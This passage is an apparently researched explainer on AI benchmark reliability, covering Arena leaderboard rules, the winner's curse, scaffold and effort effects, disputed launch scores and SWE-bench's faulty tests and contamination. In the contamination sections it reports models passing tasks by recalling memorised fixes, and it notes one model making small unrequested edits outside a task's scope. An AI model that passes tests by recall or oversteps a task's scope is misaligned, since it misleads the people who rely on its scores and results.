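Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, are stricter in one respect. Arena now marks a model's score as preliminary if it tested the model before release, however many variants the developer tried. A developer that wants a score at launch for a model available only on Arena must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena added that requirement after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the public one. The text no longer includes the promise to publish every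 vote and mentions only "a fraction of the data".

New votes are the right remedy for luck because they are cast after the developer has chosen a variant. How well they work depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes, which its rules do not specify. If a variant gained 22 points by luck on its first 1,000 votes, averaging in 2,000 new votes would leave about seven of those points, while discarding the old votes would leave none. The press reports a score when a model comes out, so many readers will see only the preliminary one.

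Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the scores of all variants, including withdrawn ones, and to cap the number a developer could test at once, suggesting three as an example. Arena adopted neither change, although the two would have revealed how selective developers had been in choosing which variants to publish. Its current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test multiple variants and receive the results privately.

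### The winner's curse in ordinary rankings

Even if every developer tested one model once and published the result, the top score would still be too high on average. Sorting models by score puts lucky ones above equally good but unlucky ones, as happens when a developer picks its best variant. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases in which the winning bidder tended to be whoever had most overestimated the oil.

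Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on AI leaderboards. They define rank-induced bias as the average difference between the score shown at a given position and the true level of the model in that position. The bias is positive near the top of a group of equally good models and negative near the bottom. Only close competitors affect it much, since a model 30 points behind will never win by luck. A leaderboard with 173 entries therefore has far less bias than picking the best of 173 equally good variants would produce.

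Nobody knows the models' true levels, so the researchers estimate the bias by treating the published results as if they were the truth and holding many small imitation contests. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each task drawn.
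2. Score the models on those tasks and rank them.
3. Take the winner and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample. The difference is positive if the sample happened to suit it.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because a smaller test has more noise than the full one.
6. Subtract the result from the published top score.

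The same steps work for second place, third place and so on. The samples are smaller than the original test because the gaps between the leaders' published scores are partly luck. Using samples of 500 would mean taking those gaps as real, whereas smaller samples add enough noise to blur them. In a simulation with known true levels, the smaller samples removed about 85% of the winner's excess, compared with 68% for full-sized samples.

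In February 2026, two systems shared first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck accounted for 0.9 points of that score and adjust it to 78.3%. The ranking is also uncertain, because the two leaders won 30.5% and 29.0% of the simulated contests, while the third-placed system won 26.4%.

To show how far this doubt extends, the researchers sort systems into tiers. They find the range of ranks each system held in the middle 80% of the contests, then group neighbouring systems whose ranges all share at least one rank. This puts 13 of the 173 systems in the top tier, but the number depends on some debatable choices. Using a 95% range puts 24 systems in the tier. Accounting for the tendency of tasks from the same software project to be passed or failed together reduces the number to four, although the estimate of the winner's luck hardly changes.

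The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points, and seven of the 13 were smaller than the 0.9 points that luck is estimated to add to the top score. Many new records were therefore weak evidence that the new leader was better than the previous one. The total gain over the year is stronger evidence of progress. It was more than five points, because the other six rises were at least about 0.9 points each, and luck would inflate the year's first record as well as its last.

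Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest adjustments were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
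| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 4 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
| WildBench, requests from real users | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

Xu and colleagues checked their method by randomly splitting each benchmark in half. They picked a winner on one half and scored it on the other, so that luck on the first half would not raise the second score. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before the adjustment and 0.73 after. The errors were larger than on the full tests because each half had so few tasks.

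The method can subtract too much when one model is well ahead. In an example with two models whose true levels were 50% and 60%, the real bias was less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted about 0.18. It works best when the models are close. With true levels of 50.0% and 50.5%, the worse model won 43% of the time on a 500-task test, and the winner's score was 1.2 points too high before the correction and 0.2 after.

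The correction also accounts only for the luck of which tasks are in the test. If a developer ran ten variants and submitted the best, that choice inflates the score further, and nobody can estimate by how much from the leaderboard because it has no record of the other nine.

### Whether more tasks would help

A longer test reduces this kind of luck, but slowly. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the winner's excess takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to bring the excess down to half a point, and about 63,000 to bring it down to a tenth of a point. Rival systems often differ by a point or less, so reporting a tie may be more sensible when the top scores are close.

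For AI agents, there is a kind of uncertainty that no number of tasks will remove. An agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied nearly 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine agent benchmarks, by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. They asked how far each ranking would hold up under new conditions. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between whatever the ranking is meant to compare. (This is narrower than reliability in the sense of a system that works every time.)

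When the researchers treated each combination of model and scaffold as a single product, the rankings held up very well, with values from 0.935 to 0.994. These values cover the whole list, including weak systems that are easy to tell apart, so the leaders could still be tied. When they compared the underlying models regardless of scaffold, the values fell to between 0.148 and 0.841.

The formula for ranking models explains why longer tests often fail to help:

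reliability = M / (M + T/tasks + S/scaffolds + R/(tasks × scaffolds))

M is the variation due to lasting differences between models. T reflects how well some models suit particular tasks, S reflects how well they suit particular scaffolds, and R covers everything else. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with T and R but doesn't change S/scaffolds, which was often large because most of the nine benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the value only from 0.148 to 0.153. The value would not rise by more than about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks.

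With so few scaffolds, the estimates are uncertain. For Online-Mind2Web, the researchers put the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings at 0.151, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.577. But the general point follows from the formula and doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If a model leads because it suits the one scaffold in the test, asking it more questions in that scaffold will only confirm the lead.

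For finding out which model is generally better at agent work, adding different benchmarks helps more than adding tasks to one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of putting them all in one, would raise the value from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000 to run, but about 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach 0.71 for roughly $8,100. The researchers also checked their pooled ranking against four benchmarks they had left out. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, its agreement with them averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of the nine scores. Three of those four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

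## The system tested and the system released

A developer can run a test once and honestly report the result for a system its customers can't use. A benchmark score applies to a whole configuration: the model version, the scaffold around it, its tools, its reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the spending limit per task. Launch tables usually list the score under the model's name alone.

### How the setup changes a score

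Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic announced on 1 September 2026, are the same trained model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks some requests in areas such as hacking and biology, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance might explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

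Tools can affect scores much more. On Chartography, a benchmark of 100 tasks on reading specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% from the image alone and 86.2% when it could also run code and crop the picture. Scaffolds can also raise scores. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) notes that SWE-agent, a scaffold for programming, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points with no change to the model.

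Most developers let users choose how long a model reasons before it answers. Meta reported 58% on Humanity's Last Exam for its first Muse Spark model in "contemplating" mode, but Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% in "thinking" mode, according to *Life After Llama*. But more effort does not always help. On the programming test FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher settings it sometimes made small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file, and FrontierCode fails any change outside the task's scope. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks third at medium effort on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard and eighth at extra-high effort, which costs about four times as much. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a larger comparison of agents in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

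The number of attempts also changes the score. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) analysed public results from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies. Four systems scored 17.7 to 20.4 points above their single-attempt averages when a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. That gain would not apply to a support desk that gets one chance with each caller.

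The single-attempt score of OpenAI's o4-mini ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% across four ways of running the telecom tasks. Huang does not explain how the four differ, so the cause is unclear, but a launch table could have listed either score for o4-mini. The best choice of system also depends on cost. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded most often of the four systems, but o4-mini is the better choice for anyone willing to give up about five percentage points of success to save a dollar per task.

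### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a rating of 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta disclosed in the small print that the rating belonged to an experimental chat version, one of many it had tried on the site. People who downloaded Maverick got a different model. Voters liked the experimental version's answers, which tended to be long and chatty, with plenty of emojis.

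LMArena then added the public version to the ranking, where it came 32nd, below several models that were many months old. The company said that Meta had not interpreted the leaderboard's policy as expected, and should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of that model's contests so that people could judge the answers themselves.

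Meta replied that it experiments with all sorts of custom variants and denied training Llama 4 on test questions. It did admit promoting scores for a version that developers could not get, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Forlini (2026) recalls in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

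The released model ranked 30 places below the experimental one, a gap that is probably too large to be just luck. Voters preferred the experimental model's answers. A developer who chose Maverick because of its rank therefore got a model that voters liked much less, and had to read the small print to find out.

### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%.

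To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, given the model more computing power, or tested it on a different set of problems (180, compared with Epoch AI's 290). OpenAI had said in December that the 25% came from a setting with a great deal of computing power, and its chart included a lower figure close to the one Epoch AI later found. OpenAI also said it had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, confirmed that the two models differed. All of these explanations could be true, and the two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

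OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Fortune reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch AI to keep this secret until the day o3 was unveiled. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know, and the funding drew wide attention only after an Epoch AI contractor complained about it on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI then acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. It said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was keeping some problems back as a check.

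The funding does not show that OpenAI broke this agreement, and extra computing power is enough to explain a higher score. But readers in December 2024 had good reason to want to know that the company announcing the record had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. Neither episode is relevant to what current models can do. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on a later and harder tier of FrontierMath.

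### Four coding scores in one week

Astra came out in the same week as Fable 5.1, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four developers published results on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Muse Spark scored 75.4%, Astra 74.1%, Gemini 73.7% and Fable 67.4%. Marie points out that a reader who saw only these numbers might conclude that Meta had the best coding model and that Fable was far behind.

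Meta got its 75.4% with a "max" effort setting that it was holding back for more safety testing. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026) reported that developers could not use that setting at launch, though Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page does label the score "max". Muse Spark led Astra by only 1.3 points, or fewer than two tasks.

Anthropic blamed Fable's low score partly on the test. It said that hidden checks, often written for a single reference solution, had rejected work that was equally valid or more rigorous. Epoch AI, however, says that DeepSWE's graders check what a program does, regardless of how it is implemented. Both descriptions could be right about different tasks. But faulty checks would hurt every model, so they can explain Fable's low position only if they rejected its valid work more often than its rivals'. This is plausible because Anthropic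 says that Fable did more than some tasks required, but Anthropic does not say how many tasks were affected.

Artificial Analysis ran its own tests and ranked the models in a different order. Fable 5.1 led its Coding Agent Index with 70, and Astra scored 67, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. This suggests that Fable was not far behind at coding in general, but it doesn't prove that the DeepSWE scores were wrong, because the index combines several tests.

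The launch tables also disagreed about models that were already on sale. These are the scores that three companies published for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5:

| Test | Anthropic | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer, partial credit) | 75.4% | 68.3% | 70.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 26.9% | 50.3% | 26.9% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical questions) | 59.8% | Not listed | 56.4% |

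Some of the reasons are public. Anthropic ran OSWorld 2.0 with its own fixes to some tasks and grading scripts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* post gives a result without those fixes, for only the tasks that work offline. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI reran the Claude models, used GPT-5.4 as the grader and adjusted for answer length. The gap on AutomationBench is harder to explain. Marie suspects some combination of different test versions, scaffolds, tools, budgets and scoring. Muse Spark's 49.6% on that test is nearly twice the score Anthropic reports for Opus 5, but slightly below the score Meta reports for it.

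Copying a rival's score from a leaderboard or a launch post is normal, and Meta, Google and apparently OpenAI all did so that week. Marie objects that a company may test its new model with the newest scaffold, the highest effort setting and a carefully chosen configuration, while listing older or lower-effort results for its rivals. The difference in setup can be as small as one instruction. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and needless test files. Anthropic had found that a similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's unrequested changes, but it reported Fable's score without one. Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 63.6%, so the instruction might account for Astra's whole lead. OpenAI said the wording resembled part of its normal Codex instructions and had not been optimised for the test.

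OpenAI also revised its table after publication. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, and the post now gives 5.5% again. Two Anthropic models gained on HealthBench Professional, so not every change favoured OpenAI. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, scaffold and run. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that a lead of a point or so in the same table shows very little.

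### The case for a strong setup

Developers have a good argument for testing their models under favourable conditions. A weak scaffold can make a capable model perform badly, and sensible customers wouldn't use the model that way. OpenAI made this case in July 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

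OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, as it does in ChatGPT and Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Anyone using OpenAI's programming interface can turn on the same settings, so customers can use the setup that produced the higher score.

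The ARC Prize Foundation then tested Astra both ways on games that are not public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | With OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's settings, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the standard scaffold. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so the higher score did not simply come from more computing power. ARC Prize considers both results legitimate and will publish both kinds from now on. The standard scaffold compares models through the same minimal interface, while the developer's settings show what a model can do with the features designed for it.

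OpenAI's launch table was less careful. It put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, which both came from the standard scaffold, and mentioned Astra's different setup in a footnote. OpenAI already knew that its settings had nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, and TNW reports that Nvidia built a scaffold with which Opus 5 cleared every level. TNW admits that it had also repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%. On the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

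Even the last 1.3 points depended on the setup. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort, while the published post gave 99.9%, the score at high effort. OpenAI describes the post's scores as "the maximum at any effort". Picking the best of six effort levels raises the score a little through luck, as picking the best of six variants would.

Test results from a strong setup are more useful to some customers than to others. A software company that builds its own agent can adopt the recommended settings, write careful instructions and rerun failed tasks, so a test with a generic scaffold would understate the performance it can expect. Someone typing questions into ChatGPT controls almost none of this, and OpenAI warns that the production version may give slightly different answers from the version it tested.

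### What a fair score would disclose

A score from a strong setup is fair if readers can tell what produced it and whether they could use the same system. The developer would need to give the exact model version, whether customers can buy it, and the scaffold, added instructions, tools, effort setting, number of attempts and cost per task. It would also need to give the version of the benchmark and the grader, and the source of each rival's score. If it tuned the setup for its own model, it should either tune the rivals' setups too or add a result from the standard setup.

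Much of this is already common practice. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash names the model version and says that scores are for single attempts unless noted and that most rivals' scores were reported by their own developers. In *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, Meta promised to compare the first Muse Spark against the higher of each rival's published score and Meta's own rerun. This protects rivals from a badly configured test, although it may carry over some testing choices that favored their models. Huang recommends reporting cost and repeated attempts separately instead of combining them into one ranking.

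Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that it is normal to revise a score after publication, but that companies should report what changed in the test when they do. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that Astra's technical report did not even give the number of questions in the internal hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% represents hundreds of answers or only a few.

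## Leaked answers and faulty tests: the case of SWE-bench

A developer can disclose every detail of its setup and still publish a misleading score if the test is faulty. Faults can make scores too low, when the grader rejects correct work, or too high, when the grader accepts incorrect work or the answers were in the model's training data. SWE-bench, a family of programming tests that developers came to include routinely in the score tables they publish with new models, has had both kinds of fault. Most of its tasks are public, so outsiders could study them closely.

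### How SWE-bench works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built their tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When someone reports a bug there, another person may offer a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. It often includes new tests to show that the fix works. The researchers turned this history into tasks in three steps:

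1. Collect about 90,000 pull requests.
2. Keep those that the project accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests.
3. Run the new tests on the code before and after the fix, and keep the task only if at least one test fails before and passes after.

This left 2,294 tasks. The model gets the issue report and the code as it stood before the fix, about 438,000 lines on average. It must write a patch, a list of lines to add and remove, without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch, then runs the tests that the fix should turn from failing to passing, plus older tests (a median of 51) to check that everything else still works. The patch has to pass all of them. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

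The method produces realistic tasks with little effort, but it has two weaknesses. The programmers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, not to grade other people's fixes. Both the fix and the tests are also on the internet, where AI companies collect training data. Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of the second problem by comparing scores on tasks from before and after 2023. Given the right files to edit, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, which they found reassuring. But with scores that low, a modest effect would have been hard to see.

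### From 1,699 tasks to 500

OpenAI tackled the unfair tests first. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject a valid fix, with three people reviewing each task. OpenAI kept 500 tasks and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, about twice its 16% on the original set with the same scaffold. Some of that increase may have come from easier tasks, since the reviewers thought that 196 of the 500 would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 more than an hour.

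Epoch AI, which runs the test independently, once estimated that 5–10% of the 500 tasks still had errors after the screening. It now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### The audit of February 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found material faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

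The 59.4% is a share of the 138 hard problems OpenAI audited. It chose them because o3 kept failing them, and unfair tests are one reason a model keeps failing. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, though the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. If none of the 82 could be passed fairly, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, so a leader at 80.9% had little room left to improve.

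In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original fix that a correct solution does not need. One of these tasks comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Someone had asked for its diagram-drawing program to show the types that programmers write next to their variables. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the new test file imports but the task description never mentions. If a model solves the problem with a function of a different name, the import fails and the grader marks the task as failed before checking any diagrams.

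Another 26 problems had tests that checked for features the description left out. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs in the same function. The SWE-bench task describes only one bug but tests all three. The other seven problems had various other faults.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI first suspected contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, when GPT‑5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks were worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT‑5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

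This example shows how the two faults can combine. A narrow test fails a model that solves the problem differently from the original solution, but passes a model that has memorized that solution.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT‑5 question three models about every task. GPT‑5 knew the description, the original fix and the tests, and it had 15 turns to draw details out of the other model. A judge model rated how much new information emerged, and another check made sure that GPT‑5 had not given the answer away. People then reviewed the strongest examples that OpenAI published:

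- GPT‑5.2, given part of a one-line bug description, wrote the exact code of the fix. This included a check for a missing password, which the hint had not mentioned.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in another task, and recited four lines of code and the comment above them.

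The Opus example is the weakest of the three. The question had already told Opus roughly what the fix did, and the lines Opus recited were in the project's public code until the fix deleted them. Opus could have learned them from an old copy of the project without ever seeing the fix. The Gemini example is much harder to explain that way. OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so the three examples do not show how much recall raised any model's score.

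### Measuring the effect of memory

Other researchers have tried to measure memorisation, but every method has a weakness. One method is to ask a model which files a task involves, but a correct answer may just be a good guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models gave the right file paths up to 76% of the time for the benchmark and up to 53% of the time for files from outside it. Statistical tests can estimate how familiar a text is to a model, but they need access to the model's internal probabilities, which most companies do not provide. A third method compares a model's patch with the original. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found too little overlap on its own tasks to suggest word-for-word copying, but acknowledges that this does not rule out memorisation. A model might remember where the bug was and still write the fix differently.

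Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the tasks instead. They replaced the names inside each project, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, reworded the description, reordered the code and rewrote passages near the bug. The program still behaved the same way and had the same bug. On the 500 tasks, these changes lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT 5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Changing the names caused most of the drop, while rewording the description made little difference.

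The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder. To check, the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model, and it solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. But if the disguise had reduced its successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and chance could hide a drop that small.

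A model can also be familiar with a project, such as Django, without having seen the fix a task asks for. That familiarity makes it more useful to people who work on the project. A company with private code would not get this benefit, so the score on the disguised tasks is probably a better guide for that company.

*BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it considered contaminated and recalculated the scores of the ten leading submissions. The scores fell by up to 11.8% overall, but by more than 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours. If this is right, contamination inflates scores most on the tasks meant to show what the best models can do. Neither study suggests that memorization explains most of the success on SWE-bench Verified.

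### Tests that are too easy to pass

OpenAI's February audit was unlikely to find weak tests, because it looked only at problems that o3 tended to fail. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead started with patches that had passed the original tests, collecting 11,041 of them from the 30 leading systems. They then used GPT-5 to write tougher tests. GPT-5 first wrote tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but incorrect fixes, and added tests to catch any that still passed.

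The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or about 20%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. (Whether a project's maintainers would accept the surviving patches is a separate matter.)

The tougher tests also had faults. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks they had added tests tied to the original fix, and they revised or removed those tests. Without those 53 tasks, the average system loses 11.2 points instead of 14.6. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the number of rejections still depends on the assumptions behind the revised tests, and that the researchers classified only 100 of the rejected patches by hand.

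Their main example shows how hard it is to tell a wrong patch from a test that is too wide. A Django task requires changing how Django passes a database password to another program. The original tests used only text passwords, and 25 patches that passed them failed a new test that used other values, such as a number. Yu and colleagues call those patches wrong, but their summary of the request doesn't mention passwords that are not text, so OpenAI's engineers might have called the new test too wide. The share of wrong patches could be well below 20%, although weak tests would still matter if it were 10%.

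### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro to avoid both leaked answers and unstated requirements. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks: 731 public ones, 858 that Scale AI keeps back, and 276 from startups' private code. The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. The researchers expected these licences to discourage companies from training on the projects' code. To prevent problems like the one with `get_annotation`, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names that the tests would look for.

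In the first results, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of the startups' tasks. Either leaked public code or harder private code could explain the gap.

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, where its probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better test setups may explain some of this rise, because Deng and colleagues' paper gives a best score of 43.6% with models from September 2025.

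OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

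It sorted the faults into four kinds. The table adds leaked answers and shows which way each one pushes a score.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The test requires a function name that the description never gives | Too low |
| Underspecified description | The tests cover three bugs and the description covers one | Too low |
| Misleading description | The description asks for one space and the test expects two | Too low |
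| Low-coverage tests | The test checks how a feature handles errors, but not whether it works | Too high |
| Leaked answers | The model remembers the original fix | Too high |

The errors do not cancel out neatly, because they affect different tasks and different models. In the July audit, the engineers chose low coverage, which lets wrong solutions pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents chose it in 4.1%. Since 30% of the tasks are broken, most of the broken ones probably made scores too low and models look worse than they are.

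### OpenAI as competitor and auditor

OpenAI had something to gain from its July audit of SWE-Bench Pro. It published the results on 8 July, the same week it released its new model GPT‑5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro with GPT‑5.5, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests in Artificial Analysis's coding index. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test because some models had copied answers from the projects' files. Codex then rose from 65 to 76 on the index and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI therefore had good reason to know it would benefit if others dropped the test too.

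The incentives were less obvious in February, when OpenAI criticised a benchmark it had made and gave its own GPT‑5.2 as the first example of contamination.

Other people's checks are a better guide than motives. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. It found many tests that barely checked the required feature, and one whose expected answer was wrong. The benchmark had copied that test from a project before the project fixed a bug that made its "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of". People who don't compete with Anthropic could therefore also see what OpenAI concluded in July.

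Scale AI made the benchmark, so it had the opposite interest, but it also found widespread faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI and another company, Reflection AI, repaired the benchmark. Engineers repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Whenever they rewrote the instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or fix had to solve the task from the new text.

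Not all of these 480 tasks were broken in OpenAI's sense. For 223 of them, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to stop unrelated tests from running. Setting aside all the problems with grading software and a few miscellaneous edits leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two teams classified faults differently and may not have picked the same tasks. Of the 212, 156 had unstated or contradictory requirements, which make scores too low. The other 56 had weak tests or instructions that gave away part of the answer, which make scores too high.

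Claude Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks in the new version, a score of 99.4%. Rewriting the instructions clearly helped. For example, every setup tried on the old version had failed a task about listing the applications on a Mac, because the test expected the name "Sample" where the instructions implied "Sample.app". Once the instructions stated that detail, all five systems in the comparison solved the task. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may still remember fixes from training, so the score does not prove that Opus 5 would do as well on new code.

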